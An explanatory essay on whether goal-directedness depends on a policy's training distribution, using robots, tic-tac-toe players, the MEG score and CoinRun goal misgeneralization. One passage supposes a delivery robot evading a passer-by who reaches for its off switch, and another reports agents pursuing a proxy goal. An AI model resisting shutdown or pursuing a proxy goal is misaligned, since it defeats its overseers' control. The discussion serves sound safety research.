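# Is goal-directedness a property of a policy itself or only of the policy on its training distribution?

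## Two systems that behave alike in training

Goal-directedness is the property of acting so as to bring about a particular outcome. People attribute it to each other, a little more cautiously to animals, and now routinely to software. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that when an AI agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do. The same paper calls for definitions of "goal" and "belief" precise enough to measure whether an AI system has them. Several definitions have been proposed, but none is generally accepted. They differ, among other things, in whether goal-directedness depends only on what a system does in the situations it met in training or also on what it would do in new ones.

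Two imaginary delivery robots show how the two approaches differ. Both carry parcels along the pavements of the same city district. Engineers gave one a scripted recovery for every setback that occurred in a year of training runs, at every place where it occurred. If a van blocks the pavement on Mill Street, this robot backs up, crosses at the lights and carries on along the other side. If the footbridge is closed, it takes the underpass. The other robot has a map of the district instead of scripts, and after each setback it works out a new route to the customer's door from wherever it is.

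Suppose also that the engineers wrote the library by recording what the replanning robot did. Then both robots complete every training delivery with the same moves, and someone who watched the whole year's footage could not tell which robot was which.

### The terms

A robot's policy is the rule by which it turns observations into actions. The rule covers every observation the robot could receive, including those it has never received. The training distribution consists of the situations the robot met in training and how often each occurred. A situation is on-distribution if it is drawn from the training distribution, and off-distribution if not.

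Let T be the set of training situations, and let π₁(s) and π₂(s) be what the scripted robot and the replanning robot do in situation s. By construction, π₁(s) = π₂(s) for every s in T, but the construction does not determine whether they agree outside T. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) likewise divides the possible states of the world into those the system visited in training and those it did not.

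The frequencies belong in the definition because a robot can leave its training distribution without meeting anything strange. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Confused by baby goats, having car nightmares, struggling to move from LA*, reported examples from Serve Robotics, a company that runs delivery robots on city pavements. In Los Angeles, one robot froze in front of a pet baby goat, a new situation that its training data had not prepared it for. The company also found that routing it had tuned for the fast, crowded intersections of Los Angeles did not carry over well to Miami Beach, where drivers tend to go slowly. Los Angeles presumably has some slow drivers too, so the change between the cities may have been mostly in the proportions.

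The scripted robot's policy is a repertoire, a set of stored responses to kinds of situation, and it does not compute consequences when it acts. The replanning robot's policy is a planner. It predicts the consequences of possible actions and picks the action that best serves a goal, in this case getting a parcel to the right door. To do this it needs a world model, meaning enough information to predict what follows from an action in a given state. On a pavement this might be a map, an estimate of the robot's own position, and a rule for how that position changes when the wheels turn. The scripted robot may well contain some of the same information, since it has to recognise Mill Street somehow, but it does not use it to compare the outcomes of different actions.

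Working robots usually combine planning with fixed routines. Nav2's *Detailed Behavior Tree Walkthrough* describes one such combination, the default behaviour of a navigation package for mobile robots. The software plans by recomputing the robot's path once a second, though within a set distance of the destination it keeps the current path as long as nothing obstructs it. If the software cannot compute a path, or the robot cannot follow it, the software first clears the relevant map of obstacles. If that does not help, it works through a fixed sequence: clear both obstacle maps, spin a quarter turn, wait five seconds, back up 30 centimetres. After each successful step the robot tries to navigate again, up to a default limit of six retries. Nothing in the sequence depends on where the robot is going. Each of the two imaginary robots has only one of these parts, the planner or the fixed routine,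 but a very good version of it.

### Two families of definition

Under a distribution-relative definition, whether a policy is goal-directed depends on how it behaves over one specified set of situations. A counterfactually robust definition requires that the policy would still serve the goal if the world were different in specified ways.

Suppose we assess goal-directedness only over the year of training deliveries. Every move either robot made that year is one an observer would expect from a system trying to deliver parcels. Because their records are identical, any score that depends only on those records must be the same for both robots. If the replanning robot is goal-directed over those deliveries, the scripted robot is too, and to the same degree.

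Suppose the stated change is a burst water main that closes Station Road, which was open on every training day. The replanning robot detects the barrier, removes the street from its map and takes the canal route instead. The scripted robot's library has no entry for a barrier on Station Road, so the robot uses its default response to an obstruction it cannot classify, such as waiting and then trying the same route again. It is still there at nightfall. Only the replanning robot would serve the goal after the change, so only it counts as goal-directed.

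Both verdicts depend on which changes and situations the definition specifies. The scripted robot would have passed if the list of changes had contained only vans and closed footbridges, and its score would have dropped if the stated set of situations had included a few burst mains.

Each family has serious proponents. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) offers a measure described as holding "on distribution", while *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) counts as agents those systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) uses a looser version of the robust idea, in which a system has agency to the extent that it adapts its behaviour robustly, across a range of general environments, to achieve coherent goals. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*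 (2026) sets the strictest standard, since its "robustly capable" agent must produce an optimal policy under every shift in the distribution. The replanning robot would probably fail this standard, because its policy would no longer be optimal if somebody tampered with its position sensor.

### Three questions about the pair

The disagreement over the scripted robot contains three questions, and an answer to one of them does not settle the others.

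1. Do the two robots differ in kind?
2. Do they differ only on inputs that nobody has tried?
3. Which new situation would tell them apart?

An engineer who opened up the two robots would find a table of responses in one and a search over routes in the other. People agree on this but disagree about whether it is a difference in goal-directedness or merely in construction. In the comments on Shimi's *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* (2020), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah says that habit-like and goal-directed cognition lie on a continuous spectrum, and adds that several other people see something closer to a threshold. Joe Carlsmith also favours a spectrum in *Scheming AIs* (2023). Carlsmith puts "sphex-ish" systems, named after a digger wasp with a famously rigid nesting routine, at one end. Their apparent pursuit of a goal relies on brittle heuristics and stops when the inputs change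 slightly. Systems at the other end adapt to new circumstances and continue to promote the goal. Carlsmith suspects that humans are somewhere in the middle. For example, a trader's rules of thumb for the bond market can work better than explicit reasoning there but fail in crypto.

Some people also doubt that the question about kinds has an observer-independent answer. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score indicates only how well some formal model fits the system. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) defends the related claim that whether a system has agency depends on a reference frame, meaning a few commitments an observer has to make beforehand. One of these is where to draw the system's boundary. Nothing inside the scripted robot ever compares two routes, but a system that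 also includes the engineers and the robot they copied does contain something that compares them.

The example stipulates that the two robots acted identically in training, but their computations differed even then. The replanning robot uses time and battery power to work out routes, and a technician with access to its memory could watch it do so during an ordinary training delivery. The claim that the robots differ only off-distribution is therefore true only of their outward behavior. Untried inputs can also run out. A lookup table can cover every position in tic-tac-toe, as in the pair of players that Shah's *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018) made familiar. No library of scripts covers everything that might happen in a city, so the robots will always have some untried inputs.

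A separating test is a new situation in which a repertoire and a planner that acted alike in training would act differently. The baby goat was new, but a robot of either type might have frozen in front of it, the scripted one because its repertoire had no entry for a goat and the replanning one because its world model could not predict what a goat does next. The burst main is a better test because the replanning robot's map already contains a way around it. A tester needs a situation that is missing from the repertoire but that the planner's world model covers and its sensors can detect.

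A test can also fail in the opposite way, when both robots pass. Shah's example in the exchange with Shimi is a program that gets out of mazes by the right-hand rule, keeping one hand on the wall. It has no world model and predicts nothing, yet it solves every maze whose walls are all connected, including mazes it has never encountered. Shah considers such a program somewhat goal-directed even when a programmer has hard-coded the rule. A tester who saw it solve a hundred new mazes of this type might well conclude that it plans. To find out otherwise, the tester would need a maze with a free-standing block of walls, which the program can circle forever. A scripted robot with one or two rules this general would get through many road closures. For a test result to be strong evidence, the tester has to work out beforehand what each policy would do.

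### What the label predicts

Either robot will do for someone who only needs deliveries like last year's. The question matters in practice when someone uses the word "goal" to predict what a system will do. Shah argues that we say an agent is pursuing a goal in order to predict how it will behave in novel circumstances. The standard worry about switching off an AI system is a prediction of this kind. A machine whose goal is to fetch the coffee cannot fetch it once it is off, so we expect it to prevent the switching off, even if we have never seen it do so.

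Suppose a passer-by reaches for a robot's off switch halfway through a delivery, which nobody did in training. If the replanning robot's world model includes the switch and its effect, the robot can predict that the parcel will never arrive if it is switched off, so the action that best serves its goal is to roll out of reach. The scripted robot stops and waits, because that is the response its library holds for a person standing close by. An observer could not have predicted this difference from a year of flawless, identical deliveries. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* describes the general worry that very similar or even identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on what motivated it.

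Even when everyone agrees that a policy pursues some goal, its training may not settle which one. Researchers trained an agent to play CoinRun, a platform video game, on levels where the coin was at the end, so the same moves led to both the coin and the end of the level. Reaching the coin and reaching the end both belong to what *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* calls the training-compatible goal set, the goals under which every action taken in training was the best available. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and went to the end. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses the term "goal misgeneralization" for this type of failure, in which an agent still acts capably off-distribution but appears to optimise something other than what its designers intended. Similarly, a replanning robot that had only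 delivered to addresses with accurate map pins could have the goal of reaching the pin or of reaching the customer, and its behaviour would reveal which the first time a pin was on the wrong street.

Carlsmith imagines someone who calls a model goal-directed and means only that it does well in training: "It's a policy. It gets high reward on the training distribution." Such a person can call both robots goal-directed without predicting what either would do about a burst water main or an off switch. Carlsmith thinks the usual arguments about dangerous AI need more than this, because they depend on a goal that stays the same in situations nobody has tried. Carlsmith also lists confusion about goal-directedness among the top candidates for how those arguments might be substantially misguided.

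## A tic-tac-toe player that searches and one that looks up its moves

Unlike the scripted robot's library, a lookup table for tic-tac-toe can cover every position. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, Shah imagines two players of the game. One uses the minimax algorithm to work out the best move from the board and the rules. The other looks up the board in a giant table and makes the move listed there. The two play identically. Shah then reverses the winning condition, so that anyone who gets three in a row loses. The minimax player is still optimal, but the table player "will lose against any opponent with half a brain".

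### One position under two rules

Minimax starts from finished games and works backwards. Suppose the program plays X. It scores a finished board +1 if X has won, −1 if O has won and 0 for a draw. If the game is not over and X is to move, the board's score is the highest score among the boards X can produce with one move. If O is to move, it is the lowest score among the boards O can produce, because the program assumes that O will do whatever is worst for X. In symbols, where s is a board and s′ stands for any board one move later:

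- V(s) = u(s), the score of the result, if the game is over
- V(s) = max V(s′) if X is to move
- V(s) = min V(s′) if O is to move

The program computes V for each board it could produce and makes the move that leads to the highest score.

The squares are numbered 1 to 9, left to right, starting with the top row. X holds 1 and 2, O holds 4 and 5, and it is X's turn. With five squares empty, there are at most 120 ways to finish the game, so the scores are easy to check by hand.

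| X's move | Score under the usual rule | Score when three in a row loses |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | +1 | −1 |
| 6 | 0 | −1 |
| 7, 8 or 9 | −1 | 0 |

Under the usual rule, playing square 3 completes the top row and wins. Playing square 6 blocks O's middle row and leads to a draw, and any other move lets O take 6 and win.

Under the reversed rule, 3 completes the same row and loses at once. Square 6 loses more slowly. It leaves 3, 7, 8 and 9, and both players avoid 3, so O, X and O take the other three squares in turn and X has to take 3. X can still draw by playing 7, 8 or 9, the three moves that lost under the usual rule. One drawn game goes X 8, O 9, X 7, O 3, X 6.

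To play the new game, the minimax program only has to swap +1 and −1 on finished boards and repeat the calculation. The table's entry for this board is still 3, so the table player plays 3 and immediately loses.

Shah draws a criterion from the example. An agent is goal-directed if, for some goal, we can predict what the agent will do in new circumstances by working out which behaviour best achieves that goal. The minimax player meets this criterion with the goal of winning. Shah suspects that following its table is too strange and complicated to count as a goal for the table player. Shah would also exclude "pick actions that start with the letter A", even for a program that searches hard for such actions, but admits to having no theory of where to draw the line.

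### The rules as an input

Shah's minimax player takes the board s and the rules r as inputs, and its move is m(s, r). The table player takes only the board, and its move is t(s). Under the usual rules r₀, t(s) = m(s, r₀) for every board s, so the two players are the same function of the board. They differ only when the rules change, because the table player doesn't take r as an input.

The players agree on all inputs if an input is just a board, but not if it also includes the rule. The difference depends on the minimax program reading the rule as an input, which is easy to miss because "looks at the rules" sounds like part of what it means to search. A programmer could instead write the usual rule into the program's code. The program would then search through the consequences of its moves as thoroughly as before, take square 3 in the reversed game, and lose. Shah's own player would do the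 same if nobody told it about the change.

The reversal also shows less about the table player than it seems to, because that player's moves still fit the simple goal of getting three in a row before the opponent does. Attributing this goal to the table player correctly predicts every move it makes in the reversed game, including the losing move to 3. Under a literal reading of Shah's criterion, the table player is therefore goal-directed but has a different goal from the minimax player. The minimax program with the usual rule in its code has the same goal as the table player, because that goal predicts its moves too.

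To separate those two, a tester needs a situation in which getting three in a row requires a move that the table does not contain. The tester might use a handicap game in which X starts with squares 1 and 2, O starts with nothing, and X moves first. That board never arises in ordinary play, so the table may omit it, while the minimax program would calculate as usual and win. But a more thorough table could include it.

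### 256 sets of rules

The same is true of changes to the rules. Tic-tac-toe has eight winning lines: three rows, three columns and two diagonals. Suppose the organisers can choose before each game which of the eight count. Each line either counts or doesn't, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible sets of rules. In the position above, if every line except the top row counts, taking 3 doesn't win and O then wins with 6, so X has to block at 6 instead.

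One minimax program can play under all 256 sets if it receives the list of winning lines along with the board. The obvious lookup equivalent is a player that stores 256 tables and chooses between them according to the announced rules. This player also takes the rules as input, and it plays exactly as the minimax program does under every set. With another 256 tables for the versions in which completing a line loses, it also passes Shah's test.

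The tables take up little space. Each of the nine squares is empty or holds an X or an O, so there are 3⁹ = 19,683 arrangements, many of them impossible in play. Shah notes in the comments that the original table is "not that giant". The 256 tables together have at most 5,038,848 entries, which fit into about 2.5 megabytes at half a byte per move.

The count of 256 tables can be reduced. If no line counts, all moves are equally good, so any of the other tables will do. Since the board can be rotated or reflected, tables are needed for only 66 sets of rules, plus a short routine that does the rotating and reflecting. A player built this way is partly a table and partly a program.

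The table does become unmanageable if any three squares may count as a line, whether or not they are in a row. There are 84 ways to choose three squares out of nine, so there are 2⁸⁴ possible sets of rules, or about 1.9 × 10²⁵. Tables for all of them would need up to 3.8 × 10²⁹ entries. The minimax program does not get any longer, because it only needs a different list of lines.

### What size and shortness can show

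The difference in kind may be that a repertoire grows with the number of situations it covers and a planner does not. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* makes this idea precise. Nobody can tell from a finite number of questions and answers whether a black box contains a lookup table. But someone who also knows the length of the program inside can sometimes rule a table out, because a table must store every question it has answered and every answer it gave.

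Suppose a table has N entries, counting questions and answers separately, and the i-th distinct entry occurs nᵢ times. Even with the most efficient code, the table takes up at least Σ nᵢ log₂(N/nᵢ) bits, which is N log₂ N if all the entries are different. A table of 502 questions and their answers, all different, would therefore need about 10,011 bits, so a 10,000-bit program that answers all 502 questions correctly is not a table. This result only rules out a table. The program might be a planner, or it might be a simple rule like keeping one hand on the wall of a maze.

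Size is a good practical guide to whether a system uses a lookup table. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) argues that a lookup table would be infeasible in any complex setting, and that a system using one can only interpolate naively when it meets unfamiliar data or receives a new type of goal. So if a compact system handles many different situations, it probably isn't just using a lookup table. This inference fails for tic-tac-toe, because the whole table fits on any phone. Programmers also use tables routinely. A program that multiplies whole numbers up to 100 can calculate each product on request or store all 10,000 in advance, and few people would say that this changes what kind of thing the program is.

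Description length looks more promising than size. "Win at tic-tac-toe" is a short description of what the minimax player does under all 2⁸⁴ sets of rules, while a table filled with random moves has no description much shorter than the table. We may speak of goals partly because they let us summarise a lot of behaviour in a few words.

But Shah's table is not random. Its shortest description is probably something like "run minimax on every board and write down the answers", which is hardly longer than the minimax program. The two players are therefore about equally simple when measured by the shortest program that could generate their behaviour. The programs actually installed do differ in length, but that is a fact about how the players were built. A player can also follow a short program without having a goal. "Always take the lowest-numbered empty square" is shorter than minimax, and a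 player that followed it would do nothing to stop O from winning.

### Behaviour in every situation

Adam Shimi has defended the view that goal-directedness depends only on behaviour. Shimi defines behaviour as everything a system would do in every environment, which is far more than anyone could record. On this view, two systems that would always act alike are equally goal-directed, even if one contains a lookup table and the other a little man who thinks. Shah's original players would differ in goal-directedness because they would act differently after a rule change, but a table that covered every possible change would be as goal-directed as the minimax player.

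Shimi argues from the concept's purpose, which is to help us predict whether a system is safe and whether it can compete with other designs. Both depend only on what the system does. If two systems behaved identically but differed in goal-directedness, that difference would not help us predict either one.

One critic replied that this gets causation backwards, because goal-directedness causes the behaviour that makes a system safe or dangerous. It can therefore help us predict danger even if behaviour is no part of its definition. Similarly, patients may care about an infection only because of its symptoms, but doctors define it by the microbe. Another critic made a similar point about anger, which helps us predict who will throw a punch, although a behavioural definition of it would struggle with people who hide their anger.

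Shimi accepted most of this and agreed that the argument probably fails, but still felt that its conclusion was right. If a person would act the same way in every situation whether angry or only pretending, knowing which it is doesn't help anyone predict whether that person will throw a punch. Shimi also came to think that the real disagreement was over whether we can say which features of behaviour matter without thinking about what goes on inside. Shimi had no conclusive argument about this and proposed attempting a behavioural account to see whether it failed.

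The later *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux* is more modest. It describes the earlier writing as confused and denies that the view is behaviourism, since people who explain a system by its goals do ascribe beliefs and desires to it. It claims that we care about a range of possible behaviours, and that even a purely structural definition would have to pick out structures that produce behaviour in that range. It adds that examining a system's structure is probably the only tractable way to predict its behaviour.

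The causal objection does defeat the original argument, I think most readers would agree, but it does not show that goal-directedness is structural.

 It leaves open that several quite different structures could cause the same behaviour and all deserve the name.

### A machine made of stored conversations

The best-known argument for looking inside a system uses a lookup table whose behavior never reveals that it is one. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine for the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a person. There is a huge but finite number of strings of sentences that people could type one after another in an hour. A team of programmers picks out the strings in which one party's contributions are all sensible, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say,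 and records them on tape.

When the judge types sentence A, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. The judge then types C, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, and so on until the hour is up. The machine would also have responded sensibly to anything else the judge might have typed. Block nevertheless concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If that is right, two systems can be alike in all their actual and potential behaviour while only one is intelligent.

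Block considers the objection that no such machine could exist, because an hour's conversation might allow 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is arguing against a claim about what intelligence is. Someone could also amend the behavioural definition so that a system counts as intelligent only if it avoids this explosion in size. Block replies that this concedes the point, since the amended definition sets a condition on internal processing. The same reply applies to anyone who says that only behaviour matters and then excludes the tic-tac-toe tables for being too big.

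*On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (McDermott, 2013) gives the most detailed answer to Block. Suppose a program could model a person's mind well enough to hold the conversation. Programmers routinely use software that rewrites programs to run faster, for example by replacing a loop with the separate steps the loop would have carried out. McDermott shows that a long series of such rewritings, none of them requiring intelligence, would turn the model of a mind into Block's table. The behaviour during the hour never changes, and the mental states don't plausibly disappear at any point in the series. So anyone who thinks the original program has mental states should think the table has them too.

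We can do the same to the minimax player by running the search on each board in advance and replacing it with its result, one board at a time. After at most 19,683 replacements the program is Shah's table, and no single replacement looks like the one at which it stopped trying to win. But if the rules change halfway through the series, the program plays well on the boards where it still searches and may play badly on the others, which suggests that it loses the ability to cope with new rules gradually. McDermott's series causes no such loss within the hour, because the final table covers everything the judge could type. McDermott describes the result as the same intelligence with a shorter lifespan.

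Block's argument is about intelligence, by which Block means having thought or reason. Applying it to goals takes a further step, which is easier to resist. Calling someone intelligent is partly a way of giving credit, and Block's other main example relies on this. Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once and does brilliantly by copying each one's moves against the other. We withdraw the credit when we learn the method. If we call a player goal-directed only to predict its next move, we have less reason to care whose move it was originally. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, disputes the argument even for intelligence. It agrees that Block's machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to the machine's linguistic behaviour.

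### Saying which situations count

A third position is that the question has no answer until someone states a range of situations. Shah's two players do not differ if only the board can vary, but they do if the rule can also be reversed. Giving the table player 512 tables, one for each selection of lines with and without the reversal, removes the difference over that range, but it returns if any three squares may count as a line.

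The best argument for this position is that "all situations" is unclear. Shimi's view requires comparing what the players would do in every environment. Does that include a board with sixteen squares, or a game in which O moves twice in a row? What input would either player receive there? Someone has to choose what can vary and how the players learn of it, and the comparison depends on that choice.

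In a discussion under *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, the post's author takes a similar view. The author sees no interesting difference between two programs that agree on every conceivable input. But when the possible inputs outnumber the entries a table can hold, the table must eventually give a different output from a program that computes the function. The author applies this to people and large language models, since neither contains an entry for everything it could encounter.

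People could choose the range to get the verdict they wanted. Rajcic and Søgaard, who find problems with both behavioural and internal tests for goals, might take this as further evidence that the verdict depends on the observer. The worry is less serious when the label is needed for a particular decision. A tournament organiser who is thinking of reversing the rules needs a verdict that covers that change, even if some other range would give a different one.

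A program's structure is evidence of how it will behave in untested cases. The organiser could try the new rule on thousands of boards, or could read the minimax program, see that it takes the winning lines as an input, and predict that it will cope with selections of lines nobody has tested. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* asks under which conditions the reverse inference holds, from agent-like behaviour to agent-like structure. Limiting the program's length can help, but it rules out only lookup tables.

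Block could still say that a range of situations settles what a system can do, not what it is. It may be better to keep two senses of "goal-directed". *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* illustrates them with simple state machines, some of which have exactly one possible next state for each input, while others may have several. A machine of the first type can emulate one of the second. It then belongs to the second type by its behaviour and to the first by its mechanism, and nobody needs to decide which type it really is. In the same way, a table with an entry for every permitted rule is behaviourally goal-directed over those rules and mechanistically a repertoire.

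### Whoever compiled the table

One could also reply that the table player has no goal but its maker did. A table filled with random legal moves would take square 3 in the worked position only one time in five, and it would need similar luck on thousands of other boards. This table probably wins because somebody wanted to win and filled in the entries by running minimax or something like it.

*GAZP vs. GLUT* makes this argument about consciousness. A GLUT is a "giant lookup table", here one that reproduces everything a human brain would do. Such a table could produce papers about consciousness, but so can a mobile phone, by transmitting the words of whoever is at the other end. If somebody computed the table from a description of a brain, the consciousness was in that computation, and if somebody picked the table out of a vast bin of random ones, the consciousness was in whatever did the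 picking.

A commenter on Shah's post applied the idea to the tic-tac-toe table, and Shah agreed that some goal or specification picks out the table's behaviour from all possible behaviours. Shah added that this goal need not be long-term or inside the AI system.

Block thinks the machine is unintelligent because its processing is so elementary, not because its clever remarks come from its programmers, though he would agree that they do. He says the machine would be just as unintelligent if the same tape had come together by cosmic accident, with no programmers. *GAZP vs. GLUT* similarly concludes that a table someone drew by pure chance would not be conscious either.

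Tracing the goal to the compiler explains why the table contains good moves, but it does not make the table play any better after a reversal. If the compiler is no longer updating the table, the table player takes square 3 and loses. If the compiler learns of the new rule and has time to run minimax again, the next version of the table will have 7, 8 or 9 in that entry. To predict the next game, one therefore has to know whether the compiler is still updating the table.

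## A mouse and its cheese: scoring goal-directedness from behaviour in one environment

A mouse stands in the middle of a small grid. A piece of cheese is on its left or right with equal probability, and the mouse can tell which and makes one move. MacDermott and colleagues use this example to introduce maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), a score for how well a goal predicts what a system does, which can be computed without looking inside the system. They base it on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may credit a system with goals when doing so helps us predict its behaviour.

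### How the score works

The calculation starts with a candidate goal, written as a utility function that assigns a number to each outcome. For the mouse, the utility function assigns +1 to getting the cheese and −1 to missing it.

MacDermott and colleagues next work out how a mouse with this goal would behave. A perfect mouse would always go to the cheese, but a clumsy one might have the same goal, so they allow for every level of success. For each average utility that some policy could achieve, they take the most random policy that achieves it. At an average utility of 0.6, the mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time, whichever side the cheese is on. A mouse that always found cheese on the left but found cheese on the right only 60% of the time would have the same average utility, but the goal would not explain why it favoured the left.

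In the mouse's case, these policies choose move d in situation s with probability proportional to exp(β · E[U | d, s]), where E[U | d, s] is the expected utility of the move. β measures how strongly the mouse favours better moves. If β is 0, it moves at random, and as β grows, the probability that it makes the best move approaches 1. The 80% mouse has β = ln 2.

The third step is to find the policy of this kind that best predicts the real mouse. A prediction's accuracy is the average logarithm of the probability it gave to the move the mouse actually made. Finally, one subtracts the accuracy of a uniform guess. For a policy π and a utility function U:

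MEG_U(π) = max E_π [ Σ ( log π′(D | observations) − log(1/n) ) ]

The maximum is over the "most random" policies π′, the sum is over the system's decisions D, and n is the number of options at each decision.

If the mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction is also 80%, and its accuracy is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. A uniform guess has an accuracy of ln ½ = −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.19. If the mouse always goes to the cheese, the best prediction is 100%, with an accuracy of 0, and the score is 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two moves.

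A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because consistent failure is no more likely to be an accident than consistent success. They note that anyone who dislikes the result can negate the score of any policy that does worse than chance.

### Familiar and unfamiliar layouts

Now suppose that there are many layouts, each with two possible moves, only one of which leads to the cheese. One mouse is a planner and works out the right move in every layout. The other is a repertoire. It has the right move stored for every layout it met in training, and it picks at random in any other. On the training layouts, both mice always get the cheese and both score 0.69. The formula gives the following scores when some of the layouts are new:

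| Share of unfamiliar layouts | Repertoire gets the cheese | Repertoire's score | Planner's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1% | 99.5% | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 95% | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| 50% | 75% | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| 100% | 50% | 0 | 0.69 |

The 0.13 is ln 2 minus the entropy of a 75/25 split (0.693 − 0.562). Only the mix of layouts changes between rows, while the repertoire stays the same.

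Scoring the two kinds of layout separately and averaging the results would give about 0.35 for the half-and-half mix, compared with the pooled score of 0.13. The pooled score is lower because a single value of β has to fit every layout. The best fit is a mouse that succeeds 75% of the time everywhere, which poorly describes one that always succeeds in half the layouts and guesses in the rest. A tester who suspects a repertoire would learn more from the separate scores, but has to know which layouts are unfamiliar to compute them.

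MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the score holds only on-distribution, and add that two almost identical policies can get arbitrarily different scores if they act differently at the start and so spend their time in different places. For example, a maze might have a fork that leads to an east wing and a west wing, each with a hundred choices between cheese and no cheese. Two mice both know how to get the cheese at every choice in the east wing and at none in the west. They differ only at the fork, where the first turns east and the second turns west. The first scores about 69 (100 × 0.69) and the second scores 0. If someone moved the second mouse to the east wing, it would collect every piece of cheese there.

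So a MEG score describes a policy in a particular environment, from a particular starting point. For future work, MacDermott and colleagues suggest also looking at how behaviour changes under interventions, as Kenton and colleagues do when they define agents by adaptation. This might separate "true" goals, which predict behaviour across many distributions, from spurious ones, which predict it on one distribution, perhaps because they correlate with a true goal there.

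### The coin at the right-hand end

The best-known case of a spurious goal comes from the platform game CoinRun, in which an agent ran past a coin that researchers had moved. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the experiments. The agent started on the left of each level and had to get past enemies and obstacles to reach the coin, which gave a reward of 10 and was the only source of reward. The researchers trained their agents on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps, always with the coin next to the wall at the right-hand end. In the test levels, they put the coin in a random accessible place.

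A MEG score from the training levels could not have predicted that the agents would run past the coin. On those levels, "get the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" assign the same utility to every outcome, so both goals get the same score however the agent behaves. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) calls a level "non-distinguishing" if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal, and "distinguishing" if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal loses a given amount of true reward.

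Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and training accepts any policy whose average reward is within 0.01 of the best possible. They prove that if at most 1% of training levels are distinguishing, some acceptable policy pursues the proxy goal perfectly after training, at the expense of the true one. The theorem shows only that such a policy exists. Whether training finds it depends on what the network learns most easily.

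In CoinRun, agents went for the coin much more reliably when its position was random in just 2% of the training levels, and more reliably still when it was random in more of them. Even agents that had never seen a displaced coin in training missed it somewhat less often than they would have if it had been invisible, so they may not have been completely indifferent to it.

The researchers also tried to find out what the agents were pursuing instead. Their training method uses an "actor", which chooses the moves, and a "critic", which estimates future reward. The critic's estimates were highest at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent went through it in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, although the critic's estimate typically peaked just before the wall. They concluded that the actor's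 goal was to move right, while the critic assigned the most value to being at the wall. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes the learned goal as "go to the end of the level", which fits the agents' behaviour with displaced coins but not with the permeable wall.

### Agents and devices

One could describe the CoinRun agent as having lost its goal-directedness when the coin moved, or as having shown that it had a different goal. The formal definition in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* supports the second description. It relies on a test by Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, who compare two ways of explaining a record of behaviour. A "device" explanation specifies which outputs follow which inputs. An "agent" explanation specifies a goal and assumes that the system takes the best action for that goal, apart from occasional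 random errors. If both kinds of explanation are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives:

P(agent | record) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

Here M_g is the probability of the record averaged over the possible goals, and M_d is its probability averaged over the possible devices.

Orseau and colleagues tried this in a grid with four coloured balloons as possible goals. Their devices responded only to the type of square in front of them and to their own last move. With 24 such combinations and four possible responses to each, there are 4²⁴ devices, or about 2.8 × 10¹⁴. When the system went straight to the magenta balloon, the log-probability of its path was −11.31 under the agent explanation and −18.16 under the device explanation, which made the probability that it was an agent about 0.999. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the figures were −37.48 and −18.01, so it was almost certainly a device.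 A system that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away still counted as an agent.

An agent in this sense need not plan. Orseau and colleagues discuss AlphaGo's policy network, which they call entirely reactive because it can play Go at a high level without searching through future moves. A mechanical description of the network would consist mostly of a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas it is easy to say that it wants to win at Go. The criterion is which description is simpler, and a set of reactions can have a simple description in terms of a goal.

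Under the definition in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a policy misgeneralises its goal if it gets low reward in a new environment and its behaviour there is, on average, more probable under the agent explanation. The researchers did not calculate this for CoinRun, since the calculation quickly becomes intractable in complex environments. They did it for paths that they constructed by rule in a 20-by-20 grid:

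| How the policy behaves | Where the test begins | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal's usual square, and the goal is there | Random square | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual square, but the goal has moved | Random square | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | Random square | 0.9999 |
| Follows one memorised path and moves at random until it meets it | Random square | 0.0674 |

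The definition separates the policy that heads for the wrong destination from the one that has only memorised a path. But the results do not include the memorising policy at its usual starting point. There it would take the shortest path to the goal, as a planner would, so the formula would give both the same probability of being an agent. The low figure of 0.0674 depends on the new starting squares. Agents and devices therefore depends on the distribution as much as MEG does, although the researchers use it to describe off-distribution behaviour.

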